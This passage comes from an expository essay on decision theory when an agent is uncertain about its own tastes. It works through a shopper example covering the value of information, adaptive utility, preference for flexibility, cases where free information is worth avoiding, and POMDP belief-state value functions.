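The 55 per cent test has a positive information gain, but a shopper who can buy the mixed bag has no reason to make even a small effort to get it. The 60 per cent test has a larger information gain than the rare sign but is worth less, because the shopper never needs to act on it. If the shop runs out of mixed bags, the 60 per cent test becomes worth more than the rare sign. Their information gains stay the same, because the formula for information gain doesn't include the shopper's options or utilities.

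In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one test is at least as good as another for every possible decision if and only if we could produce the second test's results by adding noise to the first's. We can turn the 80 per cent test into the 55 per cent test by sometimes scrambling its result, so no shopper should prefer the 55 per cent test. We can't turn the 60 per cent test into the rare sign, or the rare sign into the 60 per cent test, so which is better depends on what is for sale.

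Information about tastes and information about the world can also be useless separately but valuable together. The following example adapts one from Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) to the shopper. The shopper must choose between two closed boxes, one of carrots and one of apples, without knowing which is which. Without more information, either box has an expected utility of 5. Labels on the boxes are worth 5 to someone who knows their own taste, but nothing to a shopper who thinks they are equally likely to prefer either food. A taste test alone is also worth nothing, since the shopper would still have to pick a box at random. The labels and the test together raise expected utility to 10. Information gain doesn't reflect this interaction, because the labels and the test provide one bit each and two bits together.

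Facts about the world do not always become more valuable as an agent becomes surer of its tastes, although they do in Houlding's example. Suppose one candidate utility function gives carrots and apples equal utility, while the other gives one of them much more. As the agent becomes more confident in the first candidate, a label steadily loses value, because it matters less which box the agent opens. Meanwhile, the agent's uncertainty about its tastes first rises and then falls. To decide how much effort to spend on learning, an agent should therefore calculate the value of information directly from its options and candidate utilities.

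### Learning by trying

Often the only way to find out whether we like something is to buy it. The economist Herbert Simon remarked in 1955 that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot built a theory of adaptive utility on this idea. The agent assigns probabilities to the unknown parameters of its utility function. It compares the utility it expected from a purchase with the utility it got, and updates those probabilities by Bayes' theorem. In *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (1987), Cyert and DeGroot describe trying different goods and brands as an investment whose return is information.

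Houlding's thesis develops the theory and gives an example solvable by hand. A diner eats an apple or a banana at each of n lunches. An apple has utility 1. The diner has never eaten a banana and thinks its utility is 0 with probability q and 2 otherwise, but will know which after eating one.

If the diner only ever eats apples, the total is n. If they start with a banana, then with probability q they get 0 from it and return to apples for the other n − 1 lunches. With probability 1 − q they eat bananas throughout and get 2n. The expected total is q(n − 1) + 2(1 − q)n, which exceeds n exactly when

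q < n/(n + 1).

For a single lunch, the diner should try the banana only if q is below 1/2, the same threshold that the mixture utility gives. For five lunches, they should try it if q is below 5/6. Suppose q = 0.8. The first banana has an expected utility of only 0.4, which is 0.6 less than an apple's. But trying it raises the expected utility of each of the remaining four lunches from 1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, a total gain of 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 lost at the first lunch. If the diner is going to try a banana at all, they should do so at the first lunch, when they have the most lunches left to use what they learn.

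Here the prospect of learning makes the diner more adventurous, but in another of Houlding's examples it makes the decision maker more cautious. The owner of an unreliable machine has three opportunities to replace it, and cannot undo the replacement. They lose 1.5 units of utility if they replace it at the first opportunity, 1 at the second and 0.5 at the third. They also lose utility in each period they keep the old machine. They are unsure how much the unreliability will bother them, but expect to lose about 0.51 per period. If they could learn nothing about their own attitude, they should replace the machine at once, for a total loss of 1.5. If a period with the old machine would show them whether they mind it more or less than they had expected, their best plan is to keep it for one period and replace it only if they mind it more, which reduces the expected loss to 1.42.

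Cohen expects an agent to act conservatively while it is still learning. The machine's owner does, but the diner doesn't, because the diner would learn nothing from the familiar option. Whether learning favours caution depends on which option provides the information and which options the agent can reverse.

Houlding also argues, against Cyert and DeGroot, that if an agent's first decision has no influence on what it will later learn about its utility function, it should decide as if no information were coming. Cyert and DeGroot held that the agent must still take the coming information into account, and that its best first decision will differ from the one traditional theory recommends. Houlding is right about the diner. If a friend will tell them tomorrow whether they would like bananas, they have no reason to eat one today to find out.

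But Houlding's reply is too strong as a general rule. Suppose that on Friday the shopper will have dinner with friends and find out for certain whether they like carrots or apples. On Thursday they can either order the mixed bag for Saturday or pay 1 unit of utility to leave the choice until Saturday. Without the dinner, they should order the bag, since 6 is more than 6 − 1 = 5. With the dinner, they should pay to wait, since their expected utility is then 10 − 1 = 9. The shopper will learn the same thing on Friday either way, but they can use it only if they wait to choose. Cyert and DeGroot are right about cases like this, in which an early choice limits later ones.

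### Paying to keep options open

We can also observe the shopper's uncertainty through their willingness to wait. The other shopper, who is certain of valuing carrots, apples and the mixed bag at 5, 5 and 6, would pay nothing on Thursday to postpone the decision. The uncertain shopper would pay up to 4, which is exactly what a perfect taste test is worth to them.

David Kreps turned this observation into a theorem in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which considers an agent that first chooses a menu and later picks one item from it. If the agent already knows its later preferences, a menu is only as good as its best item. A menu of carrots and apples is then as good as the better of "carrots only" and "apples only". An agent that strictly prefers the two-item menu to both of the others must think it could have more than one later preference.

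Kreps assumes that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of menus and never prefers a menu to a larger one that contains it. He also assumes that if adding certain items to a menu is worth nothing, adding them is still worth nothing once the menu has grown in other ways. For a finite set of items, these conditions hold exactly when we can represent the agent's ranking by

W(M) = Σ_s max_{b∈M} U(b, s),

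where M is a menu and each s is a possible later taste. The agent behaves as if it will learn its taste and then take the best item on the menu. For the shopper, the possible tastes are θ_C and θ_A, and U(b, θ) is P(θ) · u_θ(b). Carrots alone and apples alone are each worth 5, and a menu with both is worth 10.

An agent's ranking of menus does not determine which tastes they expect to have. Suppose there are three dishes and the agent always prefers the menu with more of them. They may expect to love one dish (utility 1) and be indifferent between the other two (utility 0), without knowing which one they will love. Or they may expect to have one of three strict rankings, 1-2-3, 2-3-1 or 3-1-2, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Both cases produce the same ranking of menus, although they have no taste in common.

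Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solve this problem by putting lotteries on the menu. In the example, suppose the menu has two coin tosses, one between dishes 1 and 2 and the other between dishes 1 and 3. Adding a toss between dishes 2 and 3 gains nothing for someone who will love just one dish, because the menu already offers each dish with a chance of one half. It helps someone who may turn out to have the ranking 2-3-1, because only the new toss avoids their least favourite dish. Dekel and colleagues prove that if every possible later taste satisfies expected utility theory, the agent's ranking of such menus determines the set of tastes essentially uniquely. In a corrigendum with Todd Sarver, they found that two of the paper's three representations, including the additive one used here, need somewhat stronger axioms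 than the paper had stated.

Even then, we cannot read off how probable the agent thinks each taste is, because the formula for W contains only the product of a taste's probability and its utilities. The shopper's choices among carrots, apples and the mixed bag were ambiguous in the same way. To remove the ambiguity, we need something besides the ranking of menus:

- Dekel and colleagues suggest adding a good that the agent values equally under every taste. A diner may not know what they will feel like eating in three months, but know how much they will care about money. What they would pay for each dish under each taste then provides a common unit.
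- Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, lets the agent's choice of menu depend on events that an observer can also see, and uses this to separate beliefs from tastes.
- Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, add the choices that the agent later makes from its menus. If it correctly foresees these choices, the two kinds of evidence together determine both the probabilities and the sizes of the utilities.

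A preference for flexibility shows that an agent expects to learn something that could change its choice. An agent may be deeply uncertain about its utility function and still place no value on flexibility, because it doesn't expect to learn anything before it chooses. A shopper who will never find out their taste values a menu of carrots and apples at 5, the same as either one alone. Nor does the preference show what the agent expects to learn about. Someone who wants both cocoa and lemonade on the menu may be unsure of their tastes, or may know their tastes perfectly and be waiting for the weather forecast. In Kreps's formula, s can stand for either the person's tastes or the weather. Choices between menus therefore can't distinguish doubt about one's own utility function from doubt about any other fact that affects what one will want.

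A willingness to experiment is more specific evidence that an agent is uncertain about its tastes. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, studies choices between pairs, each with something to consume now and a menu for later. The agent learns how much it likes a thing by consuming it, and uses this to choose from the menu. Houlding's diner, for example, would choose an apple if today's lunch were the last, but a banana if there are more lunches to come. Cooke shows that choices between these pairs partly identify the agent's uncertainty about its tastes. In a related model, Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, describe an agent that discovers its preference between two things once it has consumed them, so it decides what to learn when it decides what to consume.

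People seem to experiment in this way, though not as precisely as the theory prescribes. Houlding describes a study in which Erdem and Keane tested two models of buyers against three years of liquid detergent purchases in the United States. The model in which buyers consider what they will learn from a purchase fitted the data slightly better than the one in which they pick whichever brand looks best at the moment. In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose repeatedly between styles of music and recorded how satisfied they were after each choice. Participants explored more at the beginning when the styles were unfamiliar, as expected if they were learning their own tastes. But in the model that fitted best, people explore partly at random, and less so over time, whereas the diner in Houlding's example never picks a fruit at random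 and stops exploring after one banana.

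## When free information is not worth having

Good's theorem implies that a free slice of carrot cannot lower the shopper's expected utility. The proof is valid, so anyone with a good reason to refuse free information must violate one of the theorem's assumptions. Some violations come from the agent's situation, and others from its probabilities or how it handles evidence. The violation most relevant to utility uncertainty is doubt about whether to maximise expected utility at all.

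### Choices that are evidence

Good worked with Savage's theory, in which the probability of a state does not depend on the act. In a rival theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, the agent evaluates each act using the probability of each state given that it performs that act. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which you may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A psychologist has already tested you to predict your choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

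Suppose her predictions are right 90 per cent of the time and you value money linearly. On Jeffrey's theory, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so you should take one box.

Skyrms adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and assumes that the predictions are just as accurate for people who get this offer. If you look, you will take both boxes whatever you see, because the other box adds a certain $1,000. On Jeffrey's theory, looking is therefore a sign that the opaque box is probably empty, and you should pay up to $799,000 not to look. A follower of Savage takes both boxes either way, and so has no reason to refuse the offer. On either theory, the shopper has no reason to refuse a free taste, as long as asking for one is not itself a sign of which food they like.

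### Other people who know what you know

Information can also do harm when somebody else responds to it. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* retells an example by the economist Martin Osborne, given here with one choice of numbers. Two players choose at the same time. In each cell, the first number is the first player's payoff and the second is the second player's.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
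|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 |
| Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

In another, equally likely state, the Middle and Right columns trade places. If neither player knows the state, the second player does best with Left, since Middle and Right each average only 0.75 against Top and 1.5 against Bottom. The first player's best response is Bottom, and both get 2.

Now suppose the second player learns the state and the first player knows this. Whatever the first player chooses, the second player gets more from Right than from Left in the state shown, and more from Middle than from Left in the other state. The first player can therefore rule out Left and choose Top, and the second player gets 1.5. This is 0.5 less than they would get without learning the state. If the second player could learn it in secret, they would get 3.

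Osborne notes that a person deciding alone can always ignore information, whereas a player in a game may be worse off because others know that the player has it. Wheeler gives the economist George Akerlof's example of the used car market, where buyers may refuse to buy because they know that dealers can tell the bad cars from the good. One way to restore trade would be to make the dealers as ignorant as the buyers. The free slices could similarly cost the shopper money if the greengrocer watches the shopper's face and then sets the price.

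### Vague probabilities and infinite lotteries

Wheeler rejects the common view that only games produce cases where free information is not worth having, because people deciding alone may not have a precise probability for every event. Wheeler would pay at most €10 for a ticket worth €100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, but would not sell one for less than €90. We can represent this attitude by the range of probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

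Information could hurt someone with this attitude if they are offered, for €40, a ticket that pays €100 if a fair coin lands heads and Germany wins, or if the coin lands tails and Germany doesn't win. If p is the probability that Germany wins, the ticket pays with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is, so it is worth exactly €50. But once they see the coin, the ticket becomes a bet either on Germany or against it, and they would pay no more than €10 for either. If they expect to turn the ticket down however the coin lands, they have a reason to buy it without looking at the coin. They have less reason if their attitude permits them to buy at any price between €10 and €90, since they might buy it anyway.

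Even with precise probabilities, free information may not be worth having if the probabilities are not countably additive. Countable additivity extends the usual rule for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events from finite lists to infinite ones. Without it, a lottery over all the positive whole numbers could give every number probability zero, even though one of them is certain to win.

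The statisticians Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld studied what happens when an agent learns from such a lottery. In a simple case, someone secretly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they pick the number n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If it lands tails, they use the lottery in which every number has probability zero. They then offer to tell you the number. Every number has a positive probability given heads and zero probability given tails, so hearing any number will make you certain of heads. Your present probability of heads, however, is ½. Suppose you can take a bet that gains 1 unit of utility on heads and loses 2 on tails. You would decline it now, because its expected utility is −½, but you would accept it after hearing any number. You should therefore be willing to give up as much as half a unit of utility to avoid hearing the number. The proof of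 Good's theorem fails here because your later probabilities do not average out to your present one.

Kadane and colleagues knew of only one theory under which an agent never pays to avoid free data, namely Bayesian decision theory with a single, countably additive prior. *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) treats paying to avoid free data as a paradox, offers a geometric resolution, and discusses how to value such data. None of this affects a shopper with two possible tastes and finitely many test results, because the proof then needs only finite additivity.

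### Evidence that misleads by its nature

Good assumed that the possible observations don't overlap, so that whoever makes one can tell which one it was. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, describe a case where this may be false. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered here from 0 to 59. At a glance, you can locate the hand only to within one position. If it points at 53, you learn that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you become two-thirds confident that the number is even, although it is odd. If the number is even, a glance makes you two-thirds confident that it is odd.

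Suppose you can buy a ticket that returns $1 if the number is odd, or one that returns $1 if it is even, for 60 cents each. Before looking, you would buy neither, because each is worth 50 cents. You know in advance that you would buy the losing ticket after looking, so you are better off not looking.

One objection is that if you know the setup, you can work out that the hand is at 53, because only that position gives you the evidence "52, 53 or 54". Ahmed and Salow reply that nobody could read the clock that exactly, which suggests that one can have evidence without knowing that one has it. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible, but Good's theorem is supposed to be a platitude, so it should not depend on a contested theory of perception. Ahmed and Salow instead advise making your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first only when looking is a way of doing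 that. Their concern may also apply to tastes, since people are probably no better at judging exactly how much they enjoyed a slice of carrot than at reading an unmarked clock.

### Doubting one's own future judgement

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth considers an agent that is not certain it will update by conditionalisation. Ann can bet on the second of two tosses of a coin she knows is fair, winning 1 if she is right and losing 2 if she is wrong, or she can decline to bet. Declining is better, and seeing the first toss should not change this. But Ann thinks there is a probability ε that, if she sees the first toss, she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90 per cent confident that the second will differ from it. She would then make a bet with an expected utility of −½ by her present probabilities, so seeing the first toss is worth −ε/2. Even if Ann is in fact a perfect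 reasoner who will never make this mistake, she has a reason not to look as long as she can't rule it out.

In a second case, the first toss is useful. The coin has an unknown bias, and after seeing one result Ann should give a probability of 2/3 to getting the same result again. She can make a modest bet, which wins or loses 1, or a reckless one, which wins 2 or loses 10. If she updates correctly, she will make the modest bet, which is worth 1/3. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90 per cent confident, she will make the reckless bet, which is worth −2 by the correct probabilities. The value of seeing the first toss is

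⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε,

which is negative when ε is above 1/7.

Neth proves that any positive probability of failing to conditionalise gives free information a negative value for some menu of options. The proof assumes that the agent's errors are unrelated to which option is best. On the same assumption, doubt about one's own updating never makes information more valuable. Neth thinks this explains why teachers grade papers without seeing the names, and why some people refuse medical tests. A blood marker that has risen but is still in the normal range may prompt a patient to seek further tests they don't need.

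The shopper could make the same kind of mistake. If they overreact to one sour apple in the 55 per cent test and buy carrots, they will get 5.5 on average instead of the mixed bag's 6. However, the theorem guarantees only that a harmful menu exists. If the test is accurate and the shopper rarely overreacts, the benefit will usually outweigh the risk.

### A rule that is averse to risk

So far, the trouble has not come from a deliberate aversion to risk. Some philosophers, most prominently Lara Buchak, think that an agent may reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. On Buchak's theory, risk-weighted expected utility, we start with the utility of the worst outcome. We then add each step up to a better outcome, multiplied by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If this function is the square, a fair coin toss for 96 or 0 is worth

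0 + (½)² × 96 = 24,

which is half its expected utility. This caution is about utility itself. Expected utility theory already allows for someone who is cautious about money because each additional pound matters less to them.

An agent that is certain of this rule will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose it can keep 23 for certain or accept a gamble on two fair coins. The gamble pays 32 if the first coin lands tails. If the first coin lands heads, the gamble pays 96 or 0, depending on the second coin. Before either toss, the agent's probability of getting at least 32 is ¾ and its probability of getting 96 is ¼, so the gamble is worth

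(¾)² × 32 + (¼)² × 64 = 18 + 4 = 22,

and the agent should keep the 23. But after seeing the first coin, it would value the gamble at 24 if the coin landed heads and at 32 if it landed tails. It would gamble either way. From its present point of view, seeing the coin means exchanging 23 for 22.

Many decision theorists consider this a serious objection to the rule. Neth thinks it is a weak one, because an agent that maximises expected utility can also have reason to refuse free information. But Ann avoids information because she fears she will reason badly afterwards, whereas the risk-averse agent avoids it even though it expects to reason perfectly.

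### Asking which rule is right

We may also be unsure which of the two rules is correct, and would presumably like to find out. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, asks whether knowing would help us choose. Rita can keep a sticker, which has a utility of 32 for her, or trade it for a coin toss that wins her a mug, with a utility of 96, on heads and nothing on tails. She thinks that expected utility and the risk-averse rule with the squared probability are equally likely to be correct. Before deciding, she can ask an oracle for free which rule is correct, and she will then follow it.

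If Rita asks, she will gamble if she learns that expected utility is correct and keep the sticker otherwise. Asking therefore gives her a ¼ chance of 96, a ¼ chance of 0 and a ½ chance of 32. Its expected utility is 24 + 0 + 16 = 40. Its value under the risk-averse rule is 22, by the same calculation as for the two coins.

| | Expected utility | Risk-averse rule | Average of the two | Each rule scored only where it is correct |
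|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 48 | 24 | 36 | 36 |
| Pass | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Ask the oracle | 40 | 22 | 31 | 40 |

Rita should not ask under either rule. From her present point of view, asking amounts to choosing at random between gambling and passing, and under both rules this is never better than the better of the two options. Even if expected utility is the correct rule, Good's theorem does not apply, because Rita is not certain that she will maximise expected utility after hearing the answer.

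A natural response is to average the values the two rules give each option, weighted by the rules' probabilities. This gives 36 for gambling, 32 for passing and 31 for asking, so asking comes last. Changing the weights cannot put asking first, because both rules rank gambling above asking. The same is true of any method of combining the rules that preserves the rankings they share.

Russell's repair is to score each rule only on the cases where it is correct. Expected utility's low opinion of asking comes from the cases where the risk-averse rule is correct and Rita passes. But if expected utility is the wrong rule in those cases, Rita has no reason to accept its assessment of them. The repaired score of an act A is

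Σ_i P(V_i is correct) · V_i(A | V_i is correct),

where V_i is the value that rule i assigns. If expected utility is correct, asking leads Rita to gamble, which that rule values at 48. If the risk-averse rule is correct, asking leads her to pass, which that rule values at 32. The average is 40, so she should ask, and the answer is worth 40 − 36 = 4 to her. The scores for gambling and passing stay the same, since their payoffs do not depend on which rule is correct. U* corrects the mixture utility in a similar way.

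Russell proves that any theory which always favours asking must have this general form. It must combine each rule's verdict about the cases where that rule is correct, and give every rule the agent takes seriously at least enough influence to break a tie. The agent therefore can't simply follow the most probable rule, or even the correct one, because the correct rule might rank two options equally when the others don't.

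*Normative Uncertainty & Information Value* (Harris 2021) gives a more modest example than an oracle, a university class that leaves a student 90 per cent sure which of two rules is correct. Suppose Rita could take a free class that points to the correct rule 90 per cent of the time, and she scored it by Russell's formula. If expected utility is correct, the class is worth 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 32 = 46.4. If the risk-averse rule is correct, Rita gets 32 with probability 0.9, and 96 or 0 with probability 0.05 each, which that rule values at 0.95² × 32 + 0.05² × 64 ≈ 29.0. The average is 37.7, about 1.7 more than she would get by gambling at once.

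A class that is right only 70 per cent of the time has an average score of 33.9, so it would harm her. She would still follow its advice, because a verdict for the risk-averse rule would be just enough to make passing look better than gambling. The repair guarantees that Rita will welcome the truth about the rule, but not that she will welcome all evidence about it. What a teacher says is an ordinary fact about the world, and a risk-averse rule can give her reason to avoid learning such facts.

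### Learning the rule and learning the facts

Russell uses the case of Rico, who is unsure which of the same two rules is correct, to show that this conflict is general. Rico can keep 23 or accept a gamble. If the risk-averse rule is correct, the gamble gives him 32, 96 or 0, depending on the two coins as before. If expected utility is correct, it gives him 23 however the coins land. He can also see how the first coin lands before he chooses.

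Without that information, the options are equally good if expected utility is correct, since both are worth 23. Under the risk-averse rule, the gamble is worth only 22, so Rico should pass and keep the 23. After he has seen the first coin, the options are still equal under expected utility, but the gamble is worth 24 or 32 under the risk-averse rule, so he should gamble. He can foresee this, so he should refuse to see the coin. The argument doesn't depend on how probable he thinks the risk-averse rule is, since even a 1 per cent chance that it is correct would be enough to break the tie.

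An agent that always prefers to learn which rule is correct must therefore sometimes prefer not to learn a plain fact, unless it completely rules out rules of this risk-averse kind. It can always prefer to learn both the correct rule and the facts only if every rule it takes seriously amounts to expected utility in the cases where that rule is correct. Russell sees three possible responses but doesn't know which is right. We could give up the idea that learning the correct rule is always worthwhile, or the idea that learning the facts is. Or we could conclude that the two principles undermine each other, which would make theories that permit us to avoid information more attractive.

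Rita might also doubt her method for combining the rules, and then doubt her method for resolving that doubt. Russell treats this as just more uncertainty about what she ought to do, and holds that the correct theory determines the answer, though she may have no way to know it. Harris offers the more practical advice that, at any point, she should think further only if this seems worth the effort, and otherwise decide. This lets her stop, but it doesn't remove the conflict between the two kinds of learning.

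### Why doubt about utility is different

The shopper does not face this conflict. Russell notes that the argument allows an agent to value both empirical information and information about how good outcomes are. A gamble is worth its expected utility under both of the shopper's candidate utility functions and under U*. Because the same rule applies in every case, the shopper's taste can be treated like any other unknown fact, and Good's theorem covers a taste test, a label on a box, or both together.

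We cannot include the risk-averse rule in the outcomes in the same way. If we used outcomes such as "a mug, where the risk-averse rule is correct", we would need to give each one a number so that the averages reproduced the rule's preferences. According to the rule, a coin toss for 96 or 0 is exactly as good as 24 for certain. If we ranked gambles by their averages, an even chance of either that toss or 32 would then be better than 24 for certain. But the rule values this second gamble at only 22. No assignment of numbers to outcomes can reproduce this ranking, because the rule evaluates the whole spread of possible results together.

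Moral doubt can be of either kind. The parents who wonder how valuable a child's autonomy is can include that question in U*. But they may also wonder whether they should take fewer risks on a child's behalf than they would by maximizing expected utility. No candidate utility function can represent that second doubt, and parents who take it seriously may have reason to avoid some free information about their child.

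## A utility function over states of belief

The shopper has a reason to taste before they buy, and we can include it in an expected utility calculation in two ways. We can assign utilities to whole plans, including any tasting, or we can treat the shopper's beliefs as part of their state. Only the second approach leads to anything like a utility function for knowledge.

### Evaluating whole policies

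A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The action can be the same whatever you observe, as in "buy the mixed bag", or depend on what you observe, as in "taste both slices, then buy the food you like".

| Policy | θ_C: likes carrots | θ_A: likes apples | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy carrots | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Buy apples | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Buy the mixed bag | 6 | 6 | 6 |
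| Taste, then buy what you like | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The value of a perfect test is 4, the difference between the last two rows. We didn't need a term for knowledge, because every number in the table is the utility of a purchase. If tasting reduced utility by 1, we would subtract 1 from both cells of the last row, and tasting would still be better by 3.

In Savage's terms, a policy is just another act, since it assigns an outcome to every state. The same method works for unreliable tests.

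The drawback is the number of policies. After one test with two possible results, a shopper with three options has 3² = 9 policies for what to buy. Five such tests have 32 possible sequences of results, which gives 3³² policies, or nearly two quadrillion. It is much easier to work backwards from the purchase, which requires knowing what the shopper might believe at that point.

### Belief as a state

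The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in a state s that the agent cannot see. When the agent performs an act a, it receives a reward r(s, a), the state may change, and the agent makes an observation o that depends on the new state. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and act. The agent's belief b is a probability distribution over states, which the agent updates by Bayes' theorem after every observation.

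*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) applies this model to unknown utility functions. A computer system has to make a decision for a user and can ask the user questions first. The hidden state is the user's utility function. Asking a question has a negative reward and doesn't change the state, but the answer changes the system's belief. Making a decision ends the process, and the reward is the decision's expected utility under the user's true utility function. The shopper's problem has the same form, except that the shopper is both the system and the user.

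Although the agent cannot see s, it always knows b. We can therefore treat b as the state of a larger problem in which nothing is hidden. In this problem, as LaValle's *The Information Space as a Big State Space* explains, the observations play the part of chance, since they are all that the agent cannot predict. The best the agent can do from belief b, with n steps left, satisfies the Bellman equation:

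V_n(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) · r(s, a) + γ · Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V_{n−1}(b_{a,o}) ].

The first sum is the reward the agent expects now. The second is the average value of the beliefs it may have next, where b_{a,o} is the belief that results from act a and observation o. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count.

For the shopper, b is just p, the probability that they like carrots, and we can set γ to 1. Suppose they can take up to n tests at a cost of c each before buying. Then

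V_n(p) = max( 10p, 10(1 − p), 6, −c + Σ_e P(e) · V_{n−1}(p_e) ),

where p_e is the shopper's probability after result e. With no tests left, V_0 is the value function V from before.

Suppose the test is the 80 per cent one and costs 0.4. It moves the shopper's belief from p = 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, and V_0 is 8 at both. So V_1(0.5) = max(5, 5, 6, −0.4 + 8) = 7.6, and the shopper should take the test.

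Now suppose the first test pointed to carrots and the shopper could take another. With probability 0.68, the second test would also point to carrots and raise p to about 0.94. With probability 0.32, it would point to apples and return p to 0.5. Testing again is worth −0.4 + 0.68 × 9.41 + 0.32 × 6 = 7.92. Buying carrots at once is worth 8, so the shopper should stop after one test. Comparing whole policies would give the same answer, because the Bellman equation is only a way to organise that comparison.

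### In what sense V is a utility function

If we count beliefs as outcomes, a test is a lottery over them. For example, the 80 per cent test is an even lottery between the beliefs 0.8 and 0.2. V assigns a number to each belief, and the shopper prefers the test with the higher expected V, so V meets the definition of a utility function over beliefs.

A utility function over states of belief differs from one over states of the world, which would assign a fixed number w(θ) to each hypothesis. The value of a belief would then be the average Σ_θ P(θ) · w(θ). No test changes this average in expectation, because the agent's later probabilities average out to its present ones. An agent that valued beliefs this way would be indifferent between all free tests, including perfect and useless ones.

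V has this form only if a single act is best, or tied for best, at every belief. The proof is short:

1. Suppose V(p) = Σ_θ P(θ) · w(θ) at every belief. When the agent is certain of θ, V equals w(θ), so w(θ) is the utility of the best act under θ. Hence w(θ) ≥ u_θ(a) for every act a.
2. Choose a belief that gives every θ a positive probability, and let a* be a best act there. Its expected utility equals V, so Σ_θ P(θ) · (w(θ) − u_θ(a*)) = 0.
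3. No term in this sum is negative, and every P(θ) is positive. Each term must therefore be zero, which means that w(θ) = u_θ(a*) for every θ.
4. The expected utility of a* then equals V at every belief, so a* is always a best act.

Conversely, if a* is always best, V is the expected utility of a*, which is a plain average. This is also the case in which information is worthless.

For the shopper, w would have to be 10 under both hypotheses, because that is what they get when they know their taste. The plain average would then be 10 at every belief, but V(0.5) is 6. The gap of 4 is again the value of a perfect test. So if any agent sees value in a free test, no utility function over the world alone can reproduce how its value function depends on its beliefs.

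### What changes when the shop sells out

V depends on what is for sale, whereas a liking for carrots usually does not. If the mixed bag sells out, V becomes max(10p, 10(1 − p)).

| Probability of liking carrots | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V with the mixed bag | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| V without it | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The two functions agree at 0.6 and at 1, so the only positive affine transformation that could turn one into the other is the one that changes nothing. But they differ at 0.5, so they represent different preferences, even though the shopper's tastes have not changed. Being 55 per cent sure of liking carrots is better than being 50 per cent sure when the mixed bag is not on sale, but no better when it is.

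Removing the mixed bag makes every informative test more valuable at p = 0.5, but having fewer options can also make a test less valuable. Suppose the shopper starts at p = 0.7 and a test will move them to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. With the mixed bag, the test is worth (9 + 6)/2 − 7 = 0.5, because the shopper can choose the bag if their belief falls to 0.5. Without the bag, the test is worth (9 + 5)/2 − 7 = 0.

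Whitmeyer (2022) proved in *Making Information More Valuable* that such a change makes information at least as valuable as before, for every test and every starting belief, exactly when the new value function minus the old one is convex. Adding one useful option to a finite menu meets this condition exactly when the new option is best only at beliefs where one particular old option used to be best. The mixed bag fails because it replaces carrots at some beliefs and apples at others. Removing options can make all information at least as valuable only if the removal makes no difference or removes every option that was uniquely best at some belief.

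Whitmeyer's example is a doctor who can put a cast on an injured hand or do nothing. The hand may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone displaced. If an insurer also covers surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is displaced, information is at least as valuable as before. If it covers gentle exercises instead, a doctor who considered a cast and no treatment equally good may prescribe the exercises, and then a little more evidence has no value.

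V also depends on the horizon, the number of steps remaining. A single 60 per cent test is worth nothing at p = 0.5, but two independent tests will agree 52 per cent of the time, which moves p to about 0.69 or 0.31, where V is about 6.9. If the tests disagree, p returns to 0.5, where V is 6. The expected value is 6.48, so the two tests are worth 0.48.

A shopper who looks only one test ahead would never run the first test. Boutilier constructed a larger example to show this. Six items are arranged in a ring, and the user likes two neighbouring ones, but the system doesn't know which two. The system can choose one of six gambles, each of which yields one of two neighbouring items with equal chance, or a safe item worth about 0.75. If it learns that the user likes one particular item, the best gamble is still worth only about 0.725, so no single question changes the decision. A second question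 can identify the pair and lead to a gamble worth about 0.95. A system that values each question on its own therefore asks nothing and picks the safe item.

V is thus a utility function only for a given menu and horizon. We calculate it from the candidate utility functions and the opportunities ahead, so we have to recalculate it when those opportunities change.

### Counting information twice

Since V already includes the value of information, an agent that also receives a bonus for learning counts that value twice. Suppose the shopper maximises expected utility over policies and adds 1 unit of utility for every bit of information gain. The 55 per cent test yields about 0.007 bits. The shopper will therefore give up as much as 0.007 units to take the test, though they will buy the mixed bag whatever the result.

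That loss is tiny, but the same bonus distorts more serious choices. After one 80 per cent test has pointed to carrots, a second is worth 0.32 and costs 0.4, so the shopper should decline it. But the second test also yields about 0.18 bits, so with the bonus it seems to be worth 0.50, and the shopper takes it at a net loss of 0.08.

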